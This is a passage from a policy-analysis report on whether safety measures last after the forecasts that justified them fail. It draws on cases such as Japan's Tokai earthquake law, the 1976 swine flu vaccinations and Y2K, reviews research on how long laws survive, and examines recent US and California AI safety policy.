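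A chart by Japanese Law Translation, a government website, sets out the procedure. Instruments monitor the ground continuously. If they detect something abnormal, the head of the Japan Meteorological Agency reports to the prime minister, who takes the matter to the cabinet and declares an alert. Local governments, hospitals, department stores and railways then carry out plans they have written and rehearsed. According to Shizuoka Prefecture's summary of a government working group on the Nankai Trough, an alert would have stopped bullet trains and closed motorways to ordinary traffic in an area with about 13 million people, and residents at risk from tsunamis or landslides would have left their homes.

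The government expected such an alert to come two or three days, or perhaps only hours, before the earthquake. A critical article in The Japan Times (2017) roughly estimated that each day of an alert would cost ¥500 billion, or 0.1% of Japan's annual output. In practice the alarm cost very little, because no prime minister ever declared an alert.

The forecast had no deadline, so the passing of a date could not discredit it. But disasters elsewhere should have cast doubt on earthquake prediction itself. In 1995 an earthquake that nobody had predicted killed more than 6,400 people in and around Kobe. The government replaced its headquarters for promoting earthquake prediction with a broader research body, but the law stayed in force. In 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake and its tsunami left about 20,000 people dead or missing in the northeast. Robert Geller, an American seismologist at the University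 of Tokyo, then called on the government to tell the public that earthquakes couldn't be predicted and to repeal the law, according to AFP's *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011). Five years later the government was planning to extend the law to a much longer stretch of coast, which The Japan Times (2016) criticized in an editorial.

Officials gave up the assumption that the earthquake could be predicted in August 2017. Kamaya (2019) reports in *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake* that a government committee found it difficult to predict the time, place and size of an earthquake with high certainty. In November, the Meteorological Agency replaced its Tokai bulletins with a new service for the whole Nankai Trough, the undersea trench along Japan's southern coast. Shimada, a city in the Tokai region, explained in a 2017 notice about the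 new earthquake information that the government would in effect no longer declare alerts. However, Geller (2019) noted in *The 'Imminent' Nankai Trough Mega Quake* that the 1978 law had not been repealed.

Japan's effort to predict the Tokai earthquake lasted so long partly because its defenders could always ask for more research. According to *Review of Predicting Disasters* (2025), which discusses a history of Japanese earthquake prediction, advocates kept saying that scientists could reduce the uncertainty, while sceptics thought much of it was irreducible. The review also describes a subtle shift of attention from the Tokai earthquake to a larger one along the Nankai Trough. This new and more frightening threat made it easier to drop the old prediction without admitting that the whole effort had been misguided.

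Local governments also had money at stake. A related law with a time limit gave the region extra national subsidies for sea defences, safer public buildings and evacuation routes. Shizuoka's city council needed these subsidies whether or not anyone could forecast the earthquake's date. In 2019 and again in 2024, it passed a resolution asking for an extension before the current plan ran out the following March. Parliament had evidently agreed the first time. In the 2024 resolution, the council still referred to the Tokai earthquake, seven years after the government had given up on predicting it, but also cited the 2011 disaster and a recent earthquake on the Noto peninsula.

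This spending probably did more good than the alarm could have, because sea walls, unlike the alarm, protect people even if nobody predicts the earthquake. In *Disaster Prevention Measures for the Tokai Earthquake*, Iwata (2002) reports the prefecture's estimate that new sea walls and floodgates had cut the number of people a tsunami would kill from 810 to 230. Iwata was an official describing his own prefecture's model, and no tsunami has tested the estimate.

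Critics say that the law drew attention away from the rest of Japan. Kawada reports that before the Kobe earthquake, research on ground shaking and how to prepare for it was poorly received because it was "useless for prediction". Geller has compared the official hazard map with the earthquakes that followed. Destructive earthquakes hit Kobe in 1995, the northeast in 2011 and Kumamoto in 2016, but not the areas with the highest ratings.

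The case that the Tokai law drew money away from other places is strongest for Kobe, though nobody can say how many more people there would have lived without the law, since the money might not have gone to Kobe. The case is much weaker for the 2011 disaster, because by then the government was assessing earthquake risks all over the country. Matsumura (2012), in *Trends and Problems of Seismological Research in Japan*, shows that officials had forecast a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off part of the northeastern coast within 30 years. Matsumura thinks this forecast probably saved lives by encouraging people around Sendai to strengthen buildings. The forecasters underestimated the size because the leading theory implied that a magnitude 9 earthquake wouldn't happen there.

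Matsumura also mentions a prediction that would have been correct, that a deadly earthquake would hit somewhere in Japan about once every three years. Japan had 31 earthquakes that killed ten or more people in the 20th century. That prediction would have been a sound reason to strengthen schools in every region, though a prime minister couldn't have used it to decide when to stop the trains.

Officials promise much less under the system that replaced the Tokai alarm. Ohtani and Tanihara (2023), in *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough*, explain that after a great earthquake in one half of the trough, people in some areas are to evacuate, although the government puts the chance of a second one in the other half as low as 7%. The evacuation ends after a week regardless of seismic activity, because seismologists can't tell when the danger is over. Kamaya writes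 that officials chose a week partly based on how long residents would tolerate the evacuation.

Japan issued its first advisory under the new system on 8 August 2024, at a lower level that called for caution but not evacuation. Thousands cancelled holidays, and shoppers emptied the shelves of some stores, according to AFP's *Japan lifts 'megaquake' warning, tells people to 'go back to normal'*. The government lifted the advisory after a week without a great earthquake. By December it had reviewed the episode and decided on improvements, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2026).

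In 2020, GovTech described signs of complacency in Shizuoka after 44 years without the predicted earthquake. But when officials issued a warning with a low stated probability four years later, a great many Japanese took it seriously, some more seriously than officials wanted. This evidence comes from news reports, not surveys, and the people who emptied the shops may not have been the ones who had grown complacent. Still, four decades of waiting and an official retreat from prediction hadn't stopped the public from heeding earthquake warnings.

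### Browning's earthquake

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a 50% chance of a major earthquake around 3 December 1990 on the New Madrid fault, which runs through Missouri and neighbouring states. He thought unusually strong tidal forces would trigger it. In October, seismologists reviewing the claim for the USGS reported that it had no scientific basis. But huge earthquakes had struck the area in 1811 and 1812, and a small one in September 1990 made people nervous. Many schools closed on 3 December and television crews gathered in the town of New Madrid, but there was no earthquake.

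The sociologist John Farley and colleagues surveyed people in the region before and after the date. Many households had stored supplies or bought earthquake insurance, and Farley did not find that the failed prediction ended their concern about earthquakes. The surveys are good evidence against a general collapse of interest. They are weaker evidence that the episode did any lasting good, because the first survey took place when the scare was well under way and there was no measure of how prepared people had been before they heard of Browning.

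Browning's prediction created no agency or permanent law that could have been undone when it failed. Most of the measures it prompted were in people's homes. A family that had fastened its water heater to the wall had no reason to unfasten it on 6 December, whereas the family could drop an insurance policy at its yearly renewal. Experts could also easily disown the prediction because they had publicly rejected it six weeks beforehand. Seismologists who wanted better building standards in Missouri could keep asking for them without having to account for Browning's error.

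### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976, a soldier at the army base at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to one found in pigs. Tests showed that the virus had spread among other recruits. Scientists then believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, and many expected a new pandemic soon, though none could say how likely it was. The warning lost this uncertainty as it moved up through the government, and the health secretary eventually told the budget office of projections that the virus would kill a million Americans in 1976.

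President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. By late summer no other outbreak had appeared anywhere in the world. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received one. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis. The rate was later estimated at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the predicted pandemic never came.

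The health secretary under Ford's successor asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) they criticised officials for combining several choices in the March decision that could have been made separately. They didn't object to the preparations themselves. The government had to order vaccine at once if it wanted any by autumn, but it could have stored the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before deciding whether to inject everybody. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory committee, had asked what new evidence would make them change course. Nobody had settled on an answer, so when the summer passed without swine flu, no review was due and officials had no easy way to stop.

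This is the clearest case of a measure that collapsed, and the missed forecast was only part of the reason. The vaccinations started when the evidence for a pandemic was already poor, and they stopped when people were getting hurt. A one-in-100,000 risk of injury from a vaccine would clearly have been worth accepting during a deadly pandemic, but it was too high without one.

The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job over the affair, and officials remembered it for decades. Public vaccination survived, and in 1977 the federal government launched a large campaign to immunise children against other diseases. When another swine flu virus spread in 2009, American officials ordered vaccine first and decided later whether to use it, much as Neustadt and Fineberg would have wanted.

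### The year 2000 problem

Many 20th-century programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Everyone knew when the date would change, but not how many systems would fail or how badly. Some forecasters expected a recession, and a few expected power grids and food supplies to collapse. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

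Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. An American spy satellite system stopped processing data for several hours. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and staff found the error only months later. Much of the public concluded that the millennium bug had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

Successful protection and a false alarm both result in an uneventful day, which people often call the prevention paradox. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used the phrase for a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.) An uneventful day can't by itself show whether the repairs were needed. The only way to find out is to look at what the repairers found and what happened to those who made no repairs.

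The evidence is mixed on whether the year 2000 computer repairs were necessary. Engineers who moved the clocks forward in tests found real faults in banking, billing and other systems, many of which would have stopped work or corrupted records. But some countries, such as Italy, started late and spent far less than the United States, and many small businesses did nothing, yet they also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses relied less on old computers and could install corrections that others had already paid for. That explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Most likely, the core repairs to large old systems were necessary, but a good part of the remaining money went on faults that people could have fixed cheaply after they appeared.

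The Y2K repairs could hardly be undone once public opinion turned, because the new code was already running. The government offices that coordinated the work closed within months, as planned. But experts' reputations suffered, and people still mention the year 2000 when they want to dismiss a technological warning. An AI safety measure could be discredited in the same way while it was still needed. If government testers persuaded a company to fix a dangerous model in 2027 and no disaster followed, the testers would look unnecessary unless somebody had published their findings, and they would still need a budget for 2028.

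### What the surviving measures had in common

| Measure | Legal form | Cost of keeping it | Other uses | Planned review | Harm from the measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkfield network | research programme | about $600,000 a year | research, warning practice | yes, as the window closed | none known | survived until the earthquake |
| Tokai law | permanent statute | low unless the alarm sounded | sea walls, safer buildings | none until the 2010s | perhaps neglect of other regions | alarm ended in 2017, statute stayed |
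| Browning preparations | mostly private | low | useful in any earthquake | no | disruption for a few days | some probably lasted |
| Swine flu vaccinations | federal programme with its own funding | high | few | no | paralysis in rare cases | stopped after 11 weeks |
| Year 2000 repairs | company and government projects | high but temporary | newer computers | set end date | wasted money | finished |

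Legal backing only partly explains which measures lasted. The vaccination programme had the support of the president and an act of Congress, but it ended before Christmas. The Parkfield network survived with hardly any legal protection. A permanent statute helped to keep the Tokai alarm in place, but by the 1990s this was of doubtful value, because the alarm depended on seismologists predicting the earthquake, which they couldn't do.

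The small burden on the public fits the outcomes better. Neither the Parkfield instruments nor the Tokai alarm disrupted ordinary people's lives much before an earthquake came. The Tokai law survived partly because no prime minister ever used its most expensive provision, which would have stopped trains and closed shops. Critics estimated that three days of this would have cost ¥1.5 trillion. If no earthquake had followed, every railway and department store in the region would have had a reason to demand repeal.

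Having other uses also helped measures survive, especially when those uses gave someone a reason to defend the measure after the forecast no longer justified it. Seismologists wanted the Parkfield recordings, and Shizuoka's councillors wanted the sea walls, but almost nobody had a use for millions of doses of swine flu vaccine when the epidemic didn't come.

Measures could survive without a planned review, as the Tokai law did for decades, but a review affected whether keeping them made sense. At Parkfield, the reviewers admitted that the forecast was wrong and gave other reasons for the network in the same report, so its supporters no longer had to defend the predicted date of 1988. Japanese officials didn't make a similar admission until 2017. A review of the swine flu programme in August 1976 might have left the vaccine in storage, which would have prevented the injuries it caused.

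Five cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, particularly when cheap measures also tend to be harmless. The cases are also not a representative sample. People remember Parkfield because the earthquake came while the instruments were running, and the swine flu affair because it was a major embarrassment. A monitoring programme that lost its funding two years after a missed forecast, and that nobody needed afterwards, would have left little trace, and such cases could be common. Statistical studies of large numbers of laws and programmes avoid some of this bias.

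Like the tornado studies, these cases are probably too encouraging as a guide to AI, because the hazards were familiar and no industry stood to gain from shutting down the seismometers at Parkfield. If 2027 is uneventful, supporters of a government institute that tests AI models could still make much the same case that the Parkfield reviewers made in 1993. A pause in AI development is more like a Tokai alert already in effect, because it costs companies money every day it lasts.

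## Why some policies last and others are undone

Governments end, cut or alter programmes quite often. Researchers found this by counting more carefully than earlier political scientists, who thought that programmes hardly ever ended. In his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Herbert Kaufman found that when an American agency closed, other parts of the bureaucracy took over its programmes. For years afterwards, scholars assumed that too few programmes ended to be worth studying. Japan's Tokai law fits this older view, because it outlived the government's belief in the prediction behind it. A law can also stay on the books long after it has stopped doing much, so policy durability means how much of its substance a measure keeps as well as how long it stays in force.

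### Ways to undo a law

Repeal is the easiest way of undoing a policy to see. In 1988 the US Congress added prescription drug cover to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and made older people pay for it, with the richest owing an extra $800. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013) recounts how opponents falsely told all older people that they would owe the full $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer people who stood to gain most, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins.

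Legislators can also remove a law piece by piece. Congress or the courts repealed or cut back several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, some before they took effect and others with hardly any public notice (Scheffler 2024). The lost provisions included a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to hold down Medicare spending, both of which economists had counted on to control costs.

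Opponents can also weaken a law without changing its text. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, left many details to regulators, so banks could fight over each rule separately. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. Patashnik and Zelizer thought Wall Street preferred a diluted law to outright repeal, because some government oversight gave the banks cover. The lobbying also caused delays. By September 2013, the deadlines for 280 required rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61% of them. Republicans in Congress also refused to give the regulators much more money for their new duties, which weakened enforcement in a way that voters hardly see.

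Governments can also fail to enforce a law. After the American Civil War, three constitutional amendments abolished slavery and promised black Americans citizenship and the vote. Constitutional amendments are the hardest American laws to change, and nobody repealed these. But after federal troops left the South and the courts ruled against much of the Reconstruction programme, white southerners used violence and state laws to keep black people from voting.

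Finally, a measure can lose its effect because the world changes and nobody updates it, which political scientists call drift. A law that covers only AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would drift if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.

Officials who had lost faith in AI forecasts could use most of these methods without announcing a change of policy. For instance, they could freeze a testing institute's budget while the number of models it had to test doubled.

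### Airlines and taxes

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* that the fight over a law continues after it passes. The legislators who voted for it eventually leave office, and the groups that lost can organize again. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, he said that reforms tend to last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, when firms or consumers make investments that would be hard to reverse, and when opponents lose the institutions that gave them power. These are examples of policy feedback, in which an enacted measure creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival.

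American airline deregulation is his example of a reform that lasted. The Civil Aeronautics Board had protected established airlines from competition by controlling routes and fares. The 1978 law that opened the market also included a sunset clause abolishing the board. Airlines reorganised to compete, and those that couldn't adapt merged or went out of business. Any airline that later wanted its protection back would have had to persuade Congress to create a new regulator, against the wishes of rivals that had prospered without one.

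Airline deregulation has survived decades of complaints from people who regret it. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, find little reason to regret the reform themselves, but they discuss the worries behind calls for renewed regulation, which include unstable profits, the market power of dominant airlines and congested airports.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared worse. Its principles did not last, even though nobody repealed it. Its supporters wanted a simpler tax system with fewer special exceptions. Like airline deregulation, it took privileges from well-organised industries to benefit the general public. But Congress did not change how it passed tax bills or restrain lobbying, so an industry that had lost a tax break could ask for another. Even George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the law passed, pushed for new corporate loopholes as president.

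Two cases can't prove the theory, and airline deregulation differs from AI safety rules in an important way. Congress abolished the airline regulator, so opponents had no agency left to defund or capture, while an AI safety rule usually needs a regulator that keeps working. The Clean Air Act is a closer precedent because it imposes duties on industry, and Patashnik and Zelizer count it among the public-interest laws that became self-reinforcing. Patashnik's point about investment may still apply to AI, since a company that has rebuilt its release process around outside testing would save less from repeal than one that only fills in a form.

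### Why supporters often fail to appear

Medicare is the standard example of helpful feedback. Congress passed it in 1965, it was running within a year, and older people soon saw the benefits as their right. But the political scientist Andrea Campbell has pointed out that researchers tended to study cases where feedback had appeared, which made it look more dependable than it is. Patashnik and Zelizer looked for reasons feedback fails.

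Sometimes legislators spread the benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test whether intensive help could break the cycle of poverty in a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No city received enough money to make the programme worth fighting for, and within a few years the government had merged it into another programme.

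Benefits can also come too late. Social Security, the American public pension, began taxing workers in 1937 but was not due to pay regular pensions until 1942. A rival scheme for the elderly poor paid at once and became more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous, and in 1950 it strengthened the programme again. So a badly designed measure can recover if its supporters still have the votes to repair it.

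Safety laws are harder to keep in place because their benefits are small for each person and often consist of a disaster that doesn't happen. Voters lose interest after the law passes, while the companies that bear the costs keep paying lobbyists. One remedy is to give some organised group an income from the policy. If a law required AI developers to hire outside auditors, for example, the auditing firms would have a reason to defend it, even if the audits were useless.

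A law's chances of lasting also depend on the vote that created it. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that later Congresses were more likely to amend a law if more legislators had opposed it, although some amendments are friendly. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik cited a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported. A defeated party may stay angry, and it is well equipped to keep fighting the law.

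Supporters can't always avoid these weaknesses, because some of them are needed to get a law passed. Scheffler calls this the trade-off between enactment and entrenchment. The designers of the Affordable Care Act, for instance, delayed most of its main benefits until 2014, partly to satisfy budget limits. The delay made the bill easier to pass, but it gave opponents almost four years to attack a law that had not yet helped many people.

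Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts ask whether a proposal is cost-effective, fair and able to pass, but rarely whether it will last. They offer a checklist of risk factors and warning signs. In an interview, Patashnik said a policy is likely to run into trouble if its benefits are spread widely while its costs fall quickly and heavily on a particular group. He also worried about benefits that people can't see, benefits that start years after the costs, united opposition from one party, and reliance on state governments that dislike the policy.

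A pause in advanced AI development would be hard to sustain, because a few very rich companies would bear the cost and the public would not see the benefit. A government testing institute would have fewer opponents, but not many voters would campaign to save it either.

These warning signs do not reliably predict that a law will be undone. The Affordable Care Act had most of them and survived, though it lost important provisions. Five years after it passed, Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, thought its political foundations were still shaky, partly because the law's own effects had undermined public support. Patashnik attributes its survival partly to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poorer people that the law had expanded, because millions of people, many hospitals and some state governors depended on it. Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, in *Policy Threat, Partisanship,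 and the Case of the Affordable Care Act*, argue that a serious threat of repeal can strengthen support by making people notice what they would lose. An AI safety measure could benefit from this only if enough people knew it existed.

### How often Congress ends its programmes

Case studies can't show how common any of this is, so Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, tracked American federal programmes after Congress created them. They recorded whether each one ended, changed form or lost funding, and compared the party make-up of the Congress that created the programme with that of each later Congress.

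UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes data on all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 1% chance of ending outright and a 4–5% chance of either ending or changing substantially. At those rates, about one programme in ten would end within ten years, and between 34% and 40% would end or change substantially. Congress may reorganise a programme to make it work better, so a change isn't necessarily a defeat.

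Programmes that survived their first decade became less likely to be ended, perhaps because interest groups and officials had had time to build support for them. According to Patashnik's summary of the study, about 15% of programmes ended within 20 years. If the annual risk had stayed at 1%, 18% would have ended. Ragusa and Birkhead found a similar pattern for laws, whose risk of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs them. Most AI safety measures date from 2023 or later, so they will still be young when the first prominent forecast dates pass.

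A change of party in Congress also made a large difference. Terminations jumped in 1981, when Republicans had just taken the Senate, and cuts jumped again after they won Congress in the 1990s. When the party previously in the majority lost seats, programmes also received less money than they otherwise would have. This is evidence that programmes suffer when their coalition loses power, but voters may also have changed their minds about what government should do, or the new majority may have acted on evidence that a programme had failed.

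### Laws that barely passed and laws that barely failed

It is hard to tell whether passing a law has a lasting effect. Suppose 70% of voters approve a law and it is still in force 50 years later. The vote may have made little difference, because a policy that popular would probably have become law soon anyway. Comparing it with a proposal that only 30% supported would not isolate the effect of the vote, because the two differed in popularity from the start.

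The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by looking only at close votes. He collected more than 800 state policies that had been put to referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal with 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one with 49.5%, and rain on polling day could have decided which of them passed. If many more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

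Narrowly winning a vote, rather than narrowly losing it, raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers.

Freitas-Groff put the half-life of a policy at about 50 years. This seems to be the time it takes to halve the gap between the share of winning policies in force and the share of losing ones. It can't be the time it takes for half of the laws to disappear, because almost 80% of them were in force after 100 years. The gap starts at 100 points, since all the winners and none of the losers are in force on the first day. If it halved every 50 years, it would be 25 points after a century, but it was still about 40, because it shrank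 much more slowly after the first few decades. Freitas-Groff therefore thinks the half-life understates how long a vote matters. He estimates that winning keeps a policy in force for at least 100 extra years on average.

The gap between policies that passed and those that failed narrowed mostly because failed policies were adopted later. Over a century, repeal lowered the share of passed policies in effect by about 20 percentage points, while later adoption raised the share of failed policies in effect by almost 40. A campaign that narrowly loses a vote on an AI law may therefore still win later, although many of these later adoptions took decades.

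Freitas-Groff's explanation for why policies last is very different from Patashnik's. He thinks people stopped paying attention once the vote was over. He found no sign that laws created their own support over time or that voters came to favor them. The results were similar across policy topics, and costly or important laws lasted about as long as minor ones. But laws were less likely to last if they directly affected many people or had received a lot of news coverage before the election season.

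Some policies may last because the people who benefit from them defend them, and others because few people pay attention to them. Medicare pays for the care of millions of people who would notice at once if it stopped, whereas few people remember how their state voted on an obscure regulation in 1962. An AI safety measure without strong defenders would have to rely on inattention, which is unlikely because AI will probably stay in the news.

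### From referendum laws to company promises

State referendum laws are a poor guide to most AI safety measures. Almost 80% survival over a century is an average loss of about a quarter of 1% a year, while the federal programmes had a 1% risk in each of their first ten years. The periods differ, but funding probably explains part of the gap, because a programme needs money to continue, while a ban can stay in force without anyone voting to pay for it again. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in force, so a law that regulators had stopped enforcing could count as surviving.

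His smaller samples of state laws, acts of Congress and foreign referendums gave broadly similar results, which makes his findings more relevant to an AI statute such as California's SB 53. In Congress, however, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. He guesses that company policies are less durable than laws, but he is very unsure.

None of these studies compares all the legal forms that AI measures take. The table ranks the main American forms by how easy they are to undo formally, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement based on who has to agree to undo each one.

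| Form | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company promise | the company | rewrite the policy |
| Executive order | the current president | sign another order |
| Agency budget | Congress and the president | cut the money or fail to renew it |
| Agency regulation | the agency or Congress | usually a new rule after public comment, which courts can review |
| Ordinary statute | the legislature, usually with the president or governor | pass another law |
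| Law made by referendum | in some states, only the voters | hold another vote |

A company promise is the weakest kind of commitment because the organisation that bears the cost can also cancel it. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order within hours. Cutting an agency's budget takes more people, but annual funding can also lapse if nobody acts to renew it. A foundation grant is weaker than annual agency funding because a single funder can decline to renew it. Stuart Kasdin, whom the Niskanen Center also interviewed, found that paying for a programme through the tax code or as an entitlement can improve its chances of survival. Testing institutes and research programmes can rarely use either method.

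Measures that are easy to undo don't always disappear quickly. Freitas-Groff mentions research that found presidents revoked executive orders at an even lower rate than the repeals he found, although this doesn't show whether a later president would have issued the same order anyway. A company may also keep a promise for years because breaking it would be embarrassing or upset its staff. By contrast, a federal law could override a state AI statute even if the state's legislature still supported it. The constitutional amendments passed after the Civil War show that even the strongest form of law achieves little if it isn't enforced.

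A statute can also become ineffective if the only agency enforcing it loses its funding. A law requiring tests of dangerous AI models might take years to repeal, but if its inspectors depend on an annual budget, Congress could end enforcement with one spending bill.

### Does a failed justification end a policy?

None of this research tests whether laws are undone when the predictions behind them fail. Berry and colleagues measured changes in the party make-up of Congress. Freitas-Groff recorded votes and whether policies were in force decades later, but not whether the arguments for them had turned out to be true. To test this, a researcher would have to record what supporters of many laws predicted when the laws passed, check which predictions came true, and compare how long the laws lasted under similar governments.

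The nearest case is the Civilian Conservation Corps, which the US government set up in 1933 to give work to unemployed young people. During the Second World War the army and the arms factories needed those same people, and politicians no longer saw a need for the corps. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that it also had only temporary funding and administrative arrangements, and so no political base. It is impossible to tell whether the lost need or the missing political base mattered more. The comparison is also imperfect because mass unemployment was a real problem that ended, whereas a missed AI forecast might persuade people that there had never been a problem.

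Patashnik and Zelizer raised a similar question about the Dodd-Frank Act. They asked whether people would see the law as a response to a long-ago crash, and no longer necessary, if the stock market were booming ten years later. They predicted, rather than found, that the law's origins in a crisis would make that argument easier for opponents. Dodd-Frank at least responded to a crash that had happened, whereas supporters of an AI law would have to defend it by pointing to a danger that had not yet appeared.

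The evidence that lost coalitions matter is better than the evidence on concentrated costs, because the study of federal programmes measured lost coalitions directly, while the evidence on costs comes mostly from individual cases. The Medicare drug law collapsed because older people believed it would cost them too much, although they needed medicines as much as before. The swine flu vaccinations stopped when they began to injure people, months after the expected pandemic had failed to appear.

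A failed forecast would therefore probably be most dangerous to a measure that already had powerful opponents, especially after an election had brought them to power. Without such opponents, it might do little. Freitas-Groff concluded that many policies stay in force for reasons unrelated to what voters currently want, so an AI law might survive even if the public stopped believing in the danger. But the laws he studied survived because people had stopped thinking about them. A forecast for a specific year gives journalists a reason to return to the subject when that year ends, and opponents of the law can have a repeal bill ready.

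## What has happened to AI safety measures so far

In the second half of 2025, many people decided that AI progress had stalled. This offers a test of whether safety measures weaken when the forecasts behind them lose credibility. The test is only partial because no prominent forecast date had yet passed. Several measures did weaken between 2024 and 2026, but the people responsible gave other reasons, and in most cases the pressure to weaken them had begun before confidence in AI progress fell.

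### What White House officials concluded from GPT-5

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote on 9 August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the full post. According to Sacks, the doomers had expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw several companies with similarly capable models that kept overtaking one another. He thought this competition would stop any one company or government from monopolising the technology, and he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

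Sacks wrote only of the latest releases and never named GPT-5, though few readers can have doubted that it had prompted him. He was also more careful than his opening line suggests. He praised the strong improvement in AI models, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) includes his caveat that the race was highly dynamic and the situation could change. His colleague Sriram Krishnan was blunter, calling the notion of imminent AGI wrong and a harmful distraction, apparently based on GPT-5 alone.

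*AI 2027* forecast a take-off in 2027, so a close race between AI companies in August 2025 was weak evidence against it. Sacks had some evidence against the idea that one company would pull far ahead of the others, but that idea is about how AI will develop, and it could be false even if AGI came in 2027.

Some people expected disappointment with GPT-5 to affect policy. Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations, although he himself estimated that AGI was only about eight to 15 years away. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown and see preparing for transformative AI as less urgent.

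### Did the policy come before the argument?

Four months later Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The dates don't support the conclusion that officials first lost their fear of AGI and then attacked the safeguards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order to remove barriers to American AI, having revoked his predecessor's policy |
| May–July 2025 | House Republicans propose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate removes it |
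| 23 July 2025 | the White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 9 August 2025 | Sacks declares the doomers wrong |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws |

The administration had opposed AI regulation since its first week, and its allies in Congress had tried to block state laws before GPT-5 was released. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove their proposed ban on such laws from a budget bill, after governors and members of both parties objected on grounds of child safety and states' rights, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* The law firm Dentons traces the December order to the July plan in *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

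Trump's stated reasons support the same conclusion. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he complained that companies faced 50 different sets of rules, that some states were forcing ideological bias into AI models, and that some were regulating business beyond their borders. He also wanted to win a race with foreign adversaries. He mentioned neither AGI nor failed warnings, and he wrote that the country was still in "the earliest days of this technological revolution", which suggests he did not think progress had stalled.

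The argument from GPT-5 could still have had a small effect. The order requires several departments to consult the holder of Sacks's post and asks him to help draft a federal law overriding the states. Sacks, who thought the doomers had been refuted, was therefore helping to run the policy, and that belief may have made him push harder. But if the policy had depended on AGI being far away, it should have softened in 2026, when forecasts moved to earlier dates. In September 2026 Trump was still resisting calls for a slowdown because he feared giving China an advantage. The White House deadline for hiring outside safety auditors suggests some change since then, though an audit is a much weaker measure than a slowdown.

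### What became of the state laws

An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump's order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and deny the states that have them part of a federal broadband fund.

California's SB 53 has survived intact. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, seven weeks after GPT-5's release, when talk of AI progress stalling was at its height. The law requires safety plans, protects whistleblowers, creates a civil penalty, and gives companies and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office (Governor of California, 2025). It took effect in January 2026, a few weeks after Trump's order.

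SB 53's modest scope may have helped it. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as a very light-touch law based on transparency, much narrower than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. This narrowing came before GPT-5, since an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had finished its report in June 2025. A law is also harder to attack when a leading developer supports it than when the whole industry opposes it, and Anthropic supported SB 53, although OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025).

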